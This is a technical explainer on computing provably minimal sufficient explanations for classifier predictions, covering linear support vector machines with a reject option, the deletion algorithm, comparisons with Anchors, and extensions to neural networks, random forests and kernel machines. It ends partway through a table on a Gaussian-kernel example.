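# Minimal sufficient explanations beyond linear classifiers: kernel machines, random forests and neural networks

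## What is a minimal sufficient explanation, and how is one computed for a linear classifier?

A minimal sufficient explanation of a classifier's prediction is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any value were removed. Suppose a bank's model would refuse any applicant with a certain income and certain debts, whatever their age, address or occupation. Then the income and debts are a sufficient explanation of the refusal, and a minimal one if neither is sufficient alone.

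Minimal sufficient explanations belong to explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. The field's best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, score each input's importance. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) calls this feature attribution and contrasts it with feature selection, which picks out a set of inputs that accounts for the prediction. A minimal sufficient explanation is a form of feature selection, and it comes with a proof that the values of the selected inputs guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take within the stated limits.

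A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A computer can find minimal sufficient explanations for such a model exactly, usually in about a second or less. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) does this for linear support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The paper suggests that the method would carry over to very different kinds of model. How well it would carry over depends on what makes the linear case easy.

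### Sufficiency as a logical question

A classifier takes an input made up of features, such as a patient's blood pressure or the brightness of one pixel, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. An instance is one input, with a value for every feature. Each feature has a lower and an upper bound, and the input box is the set of all inputs within those bounds. With two features that each run from 0 to 1, the box is a square.

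Rocha Filho and colleagues put this into logic. E is a set of equations that fix some of the features at the instance's own values. D is the list of inequalities that describe the box. P is the statement that the classifier gives the prediction in question; for a linear classifier that answers +1, P says that the weighted sum lies above the threshold. The set E is sufficient when

E ∪ D ⊨ P

where the symbol ⊨ stands for entailment: every input that satisfies E and D also satisfies P. The question whether this holds for a given E is an entailment query.

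A solver can check the entailment without testing infinitely many inputs one by one, because the entailment holds exactly when E ∪ D ∪ {¬P} has no solution, where ¬P means that the classifier gives some other answer. A solution would be a counterexample, an input inside the box that agrees with the instance on every feature in E but gets a different class. If the solver finds one, E is not sufficient. A proof that there is none shows that every input that meets E and D also satisfies P, so the explanation is correct.

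Two groups arrived at the definition independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features. They converted such a classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same yes-or-no answers, and computed the explanations from the graph. They called them prime implicant explanations, after the Boolean logic term for an irreducible condition that makes a formula true.

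*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; presented at AAAI 2019) started from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, and used the term "abductive explanations". The approach works for any type of model that can be written as a set of constraints, provided that a solver can answer entailment queries about those constraints. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) notes that the two definitions are equivalent. Some authors call the same object a sufficient reason.

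### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues gave a short procedure for finding one minimal explanation, and Rocha Filho and colleagues adopted it:

1. Start with E equal to the whole instance, so that every feature has its observed value. This set is sufficient, because it leaves only one possible input.
2. Take one feature out of E, which frees it to take any value between its bounds, and put the entailment query to the solver.
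3. If the remaining features still force the prediction, leave the freed feature out for good. If the solver finds a counterexample, put the feature back.
4. Go on to the next feature, and stop after trying each one once.

An instance with n features therefore needs n entailment queries. One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Each extra equation in E only shrinks the region where a counterexample could lie. Consequently, every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient.

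Suppose the algorithm keeps a feature because the set without it failed the query. Later steps only remove features, so the final set without that feature is a subset of one that already failed, and it fails too. The algorithm therefore never needs to retest a feature it has kept. Removing several features at once also fails, because it leaves an even smaller set. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed.

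Subset-minimal does not mean smallest. An explanation is minimum-size if no other sufficient set has fewer features, and the deletion algorithm can miss such a set. Shih and colleagues have a toy model of university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in her favour gets in, and that decision has three minimal explanations:

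- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

If the deletion algorithm frees the grades first, it can free nothing else and returns three features. If it starts with the exam and the first application, it frees both and returns two.

A real model's prediction can have far more minimal explanations than this. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) listed the minimal explanations of 94,174 predictions by classifiers trained on 37 datasets, stopping at a million for any one prediction. Some predictions had a single explanation, some reached the cap, and the average was about 29,000. The minimal explanation a program returns is therefore often one of thousands, and which one it returns depends on the order in which it visits the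 features.

Finding a smallest explanation is much harder in general. Ignatiev and colleagues' program proposes a small set of features and uses a solver to check whether it is sufficient. If the solver returns a counterexample, the program records which free features changed value in it, since any sufficient set must include at least one of them. The next proposal is a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every recorded list, and the first proposal to pass the check is a minimum-size explanation. The number of solver queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the same two methods for models in general, with one feasibility check per feature for subset-minimal sets and this "hitting-set" optimisation for the smallest ones.

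### A two-feature example

The feature with the largest weight in a linear classifier is not always the most important one for explaining its answer. Rocha Filho and colleagues show this with a small counterexample. Their classifier computes the score −0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05, with both features between 0 and 1, and answers +1 when the score is positive. The instance f₁ = 0.0526, f₂ = 0.3 scores about 0.608, so it gets +1. Going by the weights alone, f₂ should decide this answer.

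With f₁ fixed at 0.0526, the score is lowest at f₂ = 0, where it is about 0.008. This is still positive, so f₁ alone is sufficient. With f₂ fixed at 0.3, the score is lowest at f₁ = 1, where it is −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.15. The class changes, so f₂ alone is not sufficient, although it has the larger weight. With both features free, the score can fall to −0.75, so the empty set is not sufficient either. The only minimal explanation is therefore f₁, and the deletion algorithm returns it whichever feature it processes first.

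A different instance under the same classifier, f₁ = 0.01 and f₂ = 0.9, has two minimal explanations. The lowest possible score is 0.042 with f₁ fixed and 1.05 with f₂ fixed, so either feature alone is enough. The algorithm's answer depends on the order in which it tries to free the features. If it frees f₁ first, it must keep f₂ and returns "f₂ = 0.9"; if it frees f₂ first, it returns "f₁ = 0.01". A feature missing from one minimal explanation can still be relevant, so a user who sees only "f₂ = 0.9" would be wrong to conclude that f₁ had no bearing on the outcome.

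### Why a linear score makes the query easy

For a linear classifier, E, D and ¬P are all linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution. Rocha Filho and colleagues sent each query to a standard open-source solver. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features, so the whole procedure also runs in polynomial time.

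A solver is in fact more than the problem needs. In a weighted sum, each free feature pushes the score up or down by itself, regardless of what the others do. To find the lowest score, it is enough to set every free feature with a positive weight to its lower bound and every free feature with a negative weight to its upper bound. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, a follow-up that shares an author with the 2024 paper, write this down directly. For an instance with values xⱼ, weights wⱼ, constant b and bounds lⱼ and uⱼ,

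lowest score = b + (sum of wⱼxⱼ over the fixed features) + (sum of the smaller of wⱼlⱼ and wⱼuⱼ over the free features).

If the lowest score stays above the threshold, the fixed features are sufficient for a prediction of +1. For a prediction of −1, the same calculation uses the highest score.

The formula also makes smallest explanations easy to compute. The gap is the amount by which the lowest score misses the threshold when every feature is free. Fixing a feature raises the lowest score by a gain equal to the size of its weight times the distance between its value and the worse end of its range. In the first instance above, the gap is 0.75. Fixing f₁ gains 0.8 × (1 − 0.0526), about 0.758, and fixing f₂ gains 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so only f₁ closes the gap on its own. Although f₂ has the larger weight, it gains less because its value, 0.3, is already close to the worse end of its range.

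Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that adding features in order of decreasing gain, until the gap closes, gives a minimum-size explanation. This resembles the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but here every feature has the same weight. If the k largest gains close the gap and the k − 1 largest do not, then no other k − 1 features can, because their gains add up to no more than the k − 1 largest. Sorting the features takes most of the running time, which grows as n log n. Fernandes and Rocha extended the proof to linear classifiers that may abstain, for the instances they do classify.

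The deletion algorithm would also find a smallest explanation of such an instance if it tried the features with the smallest gains first. Each freed feature uses up some of the distance between the score and the threshold, so starting with those that use up the least frees as many features as possible.

### The comparison with Anchors

Rocha Filho and colleagues tested their method against Anchors, a widely used program that looks for sufficient conditions without access to the model's internals. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes the program's output as rules that are locally "sufficient" for a prediction (quotation marks in the original). The program estimates by sampling how often the prediction stays the same when a rule holds and the other features change. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the program, states the goal formally. A rule's precision is the share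 of inputs satisfying it that keep the prediction, and its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a set threshold with high probability.

An anchor is thus a probabilistic relative of a prime implicant explanation, as Shih and colleagues observed, because it makes the same decision highly probable rather than certain. Marques-Silva points out that probabilistic sufficiency is not monotonic, meaning that adding a feature to a rule can make it less reliable. In the two-feature classifier, if both features vary uniformly over the box, the answer is +1 about 82.4 per cent of the time. Fixing f₂ at 0.3, its value in the first instance, lowers the share to 81.25 per cent. The argument that one deletion pass is enough therefore no longer applies.

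The experiment used six public datasets with 4 to 60 features, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear support vector machine on 70 per cent of the data and explained every instance. The classifiers could abstain on doubtful cases, which the researchers presented to Anchors as a third class. The table gives average results on four of the datasets, excluding instances where the classifier abstained.

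| Dataset (features) | Class | Seconds, Anchors | Seconds, deletion algorithm | Features kept, Anchors | Features kept, deletion algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | −1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.52 | 3.00 |
| Iris (4) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.89 | 2.20 |
| Wine (13) | −1 | 3.01 | 0.17 | 12.98 | 7.44 |
| Wine (13) | +1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 2.80 | 7.04 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | −1 | 26.58 | 0.42 | 29.17 | 22.29 |
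| Breast Cancer (30) | +1 | 5.84 | 0.41 | 7.70 | 23.08 |
| Sonar (60) | −1 | 233.26 | 0.86 | 51.10 | 50.39 |
| Sonar (60) | +1 | 246.14 | 0.86 | 54.86 | 51.78 |

The figure "up to 286 times faster" comes from the last row. On Iris, the two programs ran at nearly the same speed. Neither program always gave shorter explanations. On Wine, the logical explanations were 43 per cent shorter than those from Anchors for one class and two and a half times as long for the other. Rocha Filho and colleagues attribute Anchors' shorter rules to its lack of a guarantee.

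A later test found a smaller speed-up. Fernandes and Rocha ran both programs again on ten datasets, this time with logistic regression, another linear model. On Sonar's classified instances, the deletion algorithm with linear programming took 2.7 seconds on average and Anchors took 32 seconds, about 12 times as long. Anchors was faster for classified instances on two of the ten datasets. The sorting method took 3.4 milliseconds on Sonar, so most of the running time in the 2024 experiment came from solver calls that a linear model does not require.

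The same test casts doubt on the comparison of explanation sizes. Anchors' rules for classified Sonar instances averaged 2.7 features in the 2026 paper, but more than 50 in the 2024 paper. Neither paper explains the difference. The change of linear model seems a weak explanation, and Anchors' settings may well have mattered more. Whatever the cause, the 2024 result is weak evidence that guaranteed explanations are as short as sampled ones.

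The deletion algorithm kept over 50 of the 60 Sonar features for both classes, and about 56 when the classifier abstained. These explanations are correct, but they are not much shorter than the full list of features. They are this long partly because of the order in which the algorithm deletes features. In the 2026 test it kept 52.4 features on average for classified Sonar instances, while the smallest possible explanations for that model averaged 42.3. Even the smallest explanations are long because the guarantee has to hold when every free feature takes its worst value at once, however unlikely that combination is in practice.

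Explanation length also depends heavily on the trained model. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the deletion algorithm kept 22 or 23 of the 30 features with the 2024 support vector machine, but an average of 1.7 features for classified instances with the 2026 logistic regression.

On a credit card dataset, Anchors' explanations of classified instances contained 0.19 features on average, so most of them were empty. Fernandes and Rocha attribute this to the 95 per cent precision threshold, which a rule with no conditions already meets when one class is common enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared Anchors' rules with complete lists of minimal explanations and found that the rules mostly contained features that occur often in those lists, but in more than 2,000 cases a rule had none of the most frequent ones.

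In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none. Rocha Filho and colleagues measured computation time and explanation size, but did not test whether reading an explanation with 50 fixed values helped anyone understand a classifier better.

Their paper ends with three proposals for future work. The first is to adapt the method to other classifiers that can abstain, such as neural networks and random forests, which they say is easy. The second is to adjust it for non-linear support vector machines. The third is to let an explanation give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. In the two-feature example, the explanation would then report that any f₁ below 0.0625 forces the answer +1, instead of reporting only f₁ = 0.0526. The paper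 describes each proposal in a sentence or two and tests none of them.

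## What must another model supply, and what does abstaining add?

The deletion algorithm does not require a linear model. Ignatiev and colleagues called their two requirements "mild": the model must be expressible as a set of constraints, and a solver must be able to answer entailment queries about them. The solver must also be fast, because the algorithm makes one query per feature.

### Encoding, solver and cost

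The constraints have to describe the model exactly. For a linear classifier, one inequality is enough. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a neural network built from these units needs linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables that record which units are active. A researcher could encode a simpler stand-in instead, but the guarantee would then apply to the stand-in. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that it need not hold for the original model.

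The form of the constraints determines which solver can answer the queries. Linear programming handles linear inequalities over real numbers. If some variables must be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which can take exponential time in the worst case. A model that uses an exponential function or multiplies two features falls outside linear arithmetic.

The queries also must mostly run one after another. In the two-feature example, the instance f₁ = 0.01, f₂ = 0.9 keeps its class if either feature varies alone, but not if both do. A program that tested all features in parallel and freed every one that passed would return an empty explanation, which would be wrong.

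*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) explained how neural networks classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and allowed the solver up to 300 seconds per query. An explanation took just under three minutes on average, or about 0.2 seconds per query, compared with about 65 hours if every query had used its full time. To achieve this speed, *VeriX* let each free pixel change by at most 5 per cent, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

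Cheap queries do not make the smallest explanation cheap to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out both costs for classifiers with yes-or-no features:

| Model | Checking one set of features | Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
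| Free binary decision diagram (a generalisation of the decision tree) | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes a simple check for decision trees, which removes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and tests whether all the remaining leaves give the same class. The deletion algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time on a tree. Finding the smallest explanation, however, is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

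With a ReLU network, even one check is hard in the worst case, because the solver may have to try a huge number of combinations of active and inactive units. Finding the smallest explanation belongs to a class of problems, Σ₂ᵖ, that most computer scientists believe to be harder still. It requires a search for a small set of features, and within that, a search for counterexamples to each candidate set.

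Linear classifiers are easy in both columns because each feature contributes separately to the score. These contributions need not be linear. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to find smallest explanations for networks whose score is a sum of small networks, each reading a single feature. The method ranks features by how far each could push the score towards the other class, much as one does for a linear model. This ranking no longer works when features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if the small networks may each read several features, up to some fixed number.

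### When the solver cannot decide

Solvers can run out of time, and the fastest methods for neural networks compute bounds on the output instead of exact values. In both cases the entailment check is sound but incomplete. A "yes" is always right, but some true entailments come back as "unknown". The natural policy is to keep a feature whenever the answer is "unknown".

Under this policy the final explanation is still sufficient. The algorithm starts from the whole instance, which is sufficient, and removes a feature only after the check returns "yes". A sound check returns "yes" only if the smaller set is also sufficient, so every set the algorithm reaches, including the last, forces the prediction.

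Explanations are no longer guaranteed to be minimal when the solver can answer "unknown". When a complete solver makes the algorithm keep a feature, it supplies a counterexample, which remains valid however many features the algorithm frees later. An "unknown" comes with no counterexample, so the feature the algorithm keeps may be redundant. Wu and colleagues proved both results for their version of the algorithm. Freeing a feature after an "unknown" would instead give shorter explanations that might be false.

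Checking explanations by only propagating bounds through the network leaves in more redundant features when the free features may move further. Wu and colleagues compared this method with a complete solver. On MNIST, bound propagation increased the average explanation from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. On a set of traffic signs, it increased the average only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels but saved no time. They attribute the difference to the size of the permitted changes, 5 per cent for the digits and 0.5 per cent for the signs, because bounds are tighter over a smaller region. Bound propagation should therefore do worst when an explanation has to hold over the whole input box, which allows the largest changes.

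A user can at least learn which features are in doubt. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) separates the features for which the solver found a counterexample from those on which it reached no answer. In the paper's nine-feature example, an ordinary run finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on features 7 and 9, and the explanation lists all three without distinction. The new method marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary in later queries. The solver then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so the explanation grows to 6, 7, 8 and 9, with only 7 in doubt. Feature 8 is included only because feature 7 was allowed to vary. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, though, the ordinary explanation of one digit covered a large part of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples formed a small group that readers could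 interpret.

An explanation with redundant features can be shorter than one without. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) describes a shortcut for random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The shortcut looks for feature values that force the vote of every tree in some fixed majority. Such values guarantee the forest's classification, but the shortcut misses explanations where the trees that form the majority vary with the input. Its explanations take polynomial time to compute and may contain irrelevant features. In the paper's experiments, most were still slightly smaller than subset-minimal explanations, which can't lose any feature but need not be the smallest.

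### Explaining an abstention

A classifier with a reject option can abstain instead of giving an answer. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: the classifier is likely to be wrong about the input (ambiguity), or the input looks unlike the training data (novelty). Rocha Filho and colleagues addressed ambiguity with a classifier that answers +1 if the score is above a threshold t₊, −1 if it is below a lower threshold t₋, and abstains in between. They chose the thresholds after training, to minimise the error rate on accepted cases plus 0.24 times the share of rejected cases. On the Pima diabetes dataset, the classifier was right on 76.6 per cent of test cases without the reject option. With it, the classifier abstained on about 60 per cent of cases and was right on 92.2 per cent of the rest.

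The option to abstain also changes the explanations of accepted cases, which must now rule out abstention as well as the opposite class. With thresholds at ±0.5, the earlier classifier, whose score is −0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05, still assigns +1 to the instance f₁ = 0.0526, f₂ = 0.3, which scores 0.608. But fixing f₁ alone guarantees a score of only about 0.008, so the explanation now needs both features to guarantee a score above 0.5.

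For a rejected case, the prediction P is that the score lies between t₋ and t₊, so its negation ¬P is that the score is below t₋ or above t₊. A linear program cannot express "or", so each query becomes two, one for each inequality, and a feature can be dropped only if neither query finds a counterexample. Skipping the second query whenever the first finds a counterexample keeps the running time below double. On the 60-feature Sonar data, Rocha Filho and colleagues reported 1.27 seconds for a rejected case and 0.86 for an accepted one.

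With the same thresholds, the instance f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.3 scores 0.25, so the classifier abstains. Fixing only f₁ allows scores from −0.35 to 1.65, and fixing only f₂ allows scores from −0.15 to 0.65. Both ranges stay above −0.5 but exceed 0.5, so the explanation must fix both features.

Explanations of abstentions tend to be long because the free features together must not be able to move the score by more than the band's width. Here the band is 1 wide and f₂ alone can move the score by 2, so every explanation of an abstention by this classifier must include f₂. In the 2026 experiments by Fernandes and Rocha, the band for Pima was only 0.08 wide, and every explanation of an abstention contained all eight features.

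### Two budgets instead of one

For accepted cases, sorting the features by gain still gives a minimum-size explanation, with t₊ in place of zero. Sorting fails for rejected cases because each feature has two gains. Fixing a feature lowers the highest possible score by one amount and raises the lowest possible score by another, and one of these amounts can be large while the other is zero.

For example, suppose the score is f₁ + f₂ + 1.2 f₃ − 1.6, with all features between 0 and 1 and thresholds at ±0.7. The instance f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1, f₃ = 0.5 scores 0. If no feature is fixed, the score can range from −1.6 to 1.6, so an explanation must raise the minimum and lower the maximum by at least 0.9 each to keep the score between the thresholds.

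| Feature fixed | Lowers the highest score by | Raises the lowest score by |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 |
| f₃ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The smallest explanation is f₁ and f₂. But f₃ has the largest total gain and ranks second in each column. Selecting features in any of these three orders therefore adds f₃ before both f₁ and f₂ are included, which gives an explanation with three features.

Fernandes and Rocha turn the choice into a 0–1 program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Let zⱼ be 1 if the explanation includes feature j. Let H and L be the highest and lowest scores with every feature free, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the two gains of feature j. The program is:

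minimise z₁ + … + zₙ, subject to

H − (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) ≤ t₊ and L + (b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ) ≥ t₋

Such programs are NP-hard in general, but the ones in the experiments were easy to solve. Fernandes and Rocha compared their program, MINABRO, with the deletion algorithm of Rocha Filho and colleagues on ten datasets, and the table gives averages for four of them. The MNIST task was to tell the digit 3 from the digit 8.

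| Dataset (features) | Outcome | Milliseconds, MINABRO | Milliseconds, deletion | Features kept, MINABRO | Features kept, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (8) | Accepted | 1.6 | 346 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Pima (8) | Rejected | 1.9 | 333 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Covertype (54) | Accepted | 2.3 | 2,554 | 20.06 | 22.64 |
| Covertype (54) | Rejected | 4.8 | 3,360 | 43.57 | 44.51 |
| Spambase (57) | Accepted | 2.9 | 2,414 | 28.20 | 30.19 |
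| Spambase (57) | Rejected | 5.5 | 3,785 | 44.03 | 48.89 |
| MNIST (784) | Accepted | 23 | 67,574 | 253.2 | 361.3 |
| MNIST (784) | Rejected | 167 | 64,727 | 533.0 | 573.3 |

On MNIST, MINABRO solved the supposedly harder problem in 167 milliseconds, while the deletion algorithm took more than a minute on the easier one. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that this is because MINABRO solves one program per rejected case, while the deletion algorithm calls a solver for every feature. The comparison somewhat overstates MINABRO's advantage, since a deletion algorithm for a linear model doesn't need a solver for rejected cases either.

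The reductions in length are more modest. For accepted MNIST images, the smallest explanations were 30 per cent shorter than those found by deletion. For rejected images they were only 7 per cent shorter, and the figures for rejected images come from just three images. Even the smallest explanation of an abstention fixed about two thirds of the pixels. MINABRO's explanations were longer for rejected cases than for accepted ones on seven of the ten datasets.

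For rejected cases in the Heart Disease data, MINABRO kept 6.84 features on average and the deletion algorithm kept 6.61. This looks wrong, because a minimum-size explanation cannot be longer than another sufficient explanation of the same prediction. Either the two programs differed in some detail or one of them gave incorrect results. The paper does not comment on the discrepancy.

The same difficulty arises without abstaining when a model has more than two classes, because the winning class has to stay ahead of every rival. Boumazouza and colleagues encountered it in neural networks when they used bounds on the outputs to free as many features as possible at once. Each rival class had its own budget, which made the task a form of the knapsack problem that is hard in general.

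### Abstention in forests and networks

Rocha Filho and colleagues were mostly right that their treatment of the reject option extends easily to other models. If a solver can already answer entailment queries about a model, putting two thresholds on the model's score adds more queries of the same kind but doesn't make hard queries easier.

A random forest can abstain when the vote is close. For example, a forest of 100 trees might abstain when 40 to 60 of them vote for a class. To explain an abstention, the solver must show that no input with the fixed values gets fewer than 40 votes or more than 60. Both conditions are linear constraints on the number of votes, like the majority rule.

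A two-class network with a single output score works the same way. If the score is converted to a probability, usually with the logistic function, each probability threshold corresponds to a score threshold because the function is increasing. For example, abstaining between 10 and 90 per cent means abstaining when the score is between about −2.2 and 2.2. Both limits are linear constraints on the score.

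Networks with three or more classes usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. A common rule is to abstain if the highest probability is below a threshold such as 90 per cent. Unlike in the two-class case, this condition does not reduce to a limit on a single difference between outputs, and a linear solver cannot represent it exactly.

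The developer can avoid the exponentials by having the network answer only if its highest output exceeds every other output by at least a fixed margin. This rule needs only linear constraints and suits existing tools. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use already computes a lower bound on the smallest difference between the predicted class's output and the others, and checks whether that bound is above zero. The check for an accepted case would use the margin in place of zero. With ten classes, explaining an accepted prediction takes up to nine queries per feature, one for each other class whose output might come within the margin. Explaining an abstention takes up to ten per feature, one for each class whose output might exceed all the others by the margin.

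A margin rule can help to explain a softmax rule, although the two do not abstain on exactly the same inputs. With ten classes, a lead of at least 4.4 over every rival guarantees a softmax probability above 90 per cent, and a lead of less than about 2.19 over the closest rival guarantees a probability below that. Between those margins, the probability can fall on either side of 90 per cent. For a network that uses the softmax rule, the two margins therefore give a sound but incomplete check, so the explanations would be sufficient but might contain redundant features.

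## Can the method be adjusted for support vector machines with non-linear kernels?

Rocha Filho and colleagues also proposed adjusting their method for support vector machines with non-linear kernels. The deletion algorithm can stay the same, but the entailment query has to change because these machines multiply features together or put them into exponentials, and linear programming can handle neither. No published method appears to compute provably minimal explanations for the two most common non-linear kernels. Fast checks exist, but they miss some true entailments, and on some machines they miss nearly all of them.

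### What a kernel does to the score

A support vector machine with a kernel classifies an input x by comparing it with its support vectors, the training examples that fix the position of the boundary. It computes

score(x) = α₁y₁k(s₁, x) + … + α_N y_N k(s_N, x) + b

and answers +1 if the score is positive. Each sᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a positive weight set in training, and b is a constant. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, cover the two common non-linear kernels:

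- The polynomial kernel is (s·x + c)^d, where s·x is the sum of the products of matching features. Common powers are 2, 3 and 9.
- The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is exp(−γ‖s − x‖²), where ‖s − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the two inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Every kernel corresponds to a map that turns the features into a longer list of quantities. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the list holds the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The score is a weighted sum of these quantities, so the machine is linear in them, and one might try applying the linear method to them instead of to the original features.

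Running a linear program on the features derived by the kernel fails because the input bounds and fixed values apply to the original features, and the derived features cannot vary independently. Suppose a machine has one feature f between 0 and 1, and its score is f − f² + 0.1. The lowest score is 0.1, so the answer is always +1. A linear program that treats f and f² as separate variables between 0 and 1 will set f to 0 and f² to 1, giving a lowest score of −0.9, which no input can produce. Requiring one variable to be the square of the other would rule this out, but that constraint is not linear. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many derived features, so the program cannot be written down.

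The shortcut for linear classifiers, which sets each free feature to the worse end of its range, fails too. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, give a small polynomial machine whose score simplifies to about 2f₁² + 6.83f₂ + 1. If f₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and f₂ from −0.293 to 0, all four corners of this box score at least 1, but the point f₁ = 0, f₂ = −0.293 scores −1. For the instance f₁ = −1, f₂ = 0, either feature alone is sufficient. A program that tested only the corners would wrongly free both features and return an empty explanation.

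The method still works for some non-linear kernels. The histogram intersection kernel, for example, compares two inputs by taking the smaller value of each feature and adding up the results. Each feature therefore contributes separately to the score, so sorting features by gain still gives a smallest explanation. With polynomial and Gaussian kernels, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, so sorting no longer guarantees this.

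### Can a solver answer the query exactly?

With a polynomial kernel, answering the query means deciding whether a polynomial is zero or negative anywhere in a box. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any such question about addition and multiplication of real numbers, but the general-purpose algorithms in use can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

Checking entailment is already hard in the worst case for polynomial kernels of degree 2, because a fast and exact check would also solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Max-cut can be written as a quadratic by giving each point i a feature fᵢ between 0 and 1 and adding up fᵢ + fⱼ − 2fᵢfⱼ over every line that joins two points i and j. This sum is linear in each feature taken alone, so it reaches its maximum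 at a corner of the box, where every feature is 0 or 1 and the sum counts the lines between the groups. The score of a degree-2 machine can be any quadratic, including this one.

Real machines may be easier to explain than the worst case. A degree-2 polynomial in 784 pixels has 308,505 coefficients regardless of the number of support vectors, and solvers for non-convex quadratic problems could at least attempt such queries. At degree 9, the expanded polynomial would have more than 10²⁰ coefficients, so a solver would have to work with the sum over support vectors instead.

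Gaussian kernels add exponentials, and it is not known whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that one can if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which dates from the 1960s, is roughly that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations beyond the obvious ones. It was still unproved in 2025.

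The conjecture matters less for explanations because the input box is bounded. If the lowest score is above zero, a program can prove it by cutting the box into small enough pieces and bounding the score on each. If the lowest score is below zero, the same process eventually finds a counterexample. The process can run forever only if the lowest score is exactly zero.

Solvers such as dReal avoid that case with a tolerance δ. They return either a proof that no counterexample exists or a report that some input comes within δ of being one. If the deletion algorithm keeps a feature whenever the solver reports such an input, dropping any feature from the finished explanation would let the score fall to δ or lower. With a small δ, say 0.001, this guarantee is nearly as good as true minimality. With the tolerance, the solver always finishes, but it may still take exponential time.

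The decidability problem disappears if every feature is yes-or-no. The squared distance between two such inputs is the number of features on which they differ, so with n features the Gaussian kernel can take only n + 1 values. A program can compute these in advance and store them in a table. The query then becomes a search through finitely many inputs, though it can still take a long time.

### An example with two support vectors

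Take a Gaussian machine with γ = 1, b = 0 and two features between 0 and 1. One support vector is at (0, 0) with coefficient +1, and the other is at (1, 0) with coefficient −1. The instance has f₁ = 0.2, and the query is whether f₁ alone is sufficient. With f₁ fixed, the score is

exp(−0.04 − f₂²) − exp(−0.64 − f₂²) = 0.4335 × exp(−f₂²)

The score is lowest at f₂ = 1, where it is still positive (0.159), so f₁ is sufficient. f₂ doesn't affect this machine's classification of any input, because it only multiplies the score by a positive number.

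A simple program would bound each term separately, without using the common factor. The first term is at least 0.353 and the second is at most 0.527, so the score is at least −0.174. This bound is correct but too loose to confirm the entailment, because the two extremes need different values of f₂ (1 for the first term and 0 for the second). A deletion algorithm with this check would keep f₂ and return an explanation that includes a completely irrelevant feature.

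Cutting the range of f₂ into pieces repairs the bound:

| Range of f₂ | First term at least | Second term at most | Score at least |
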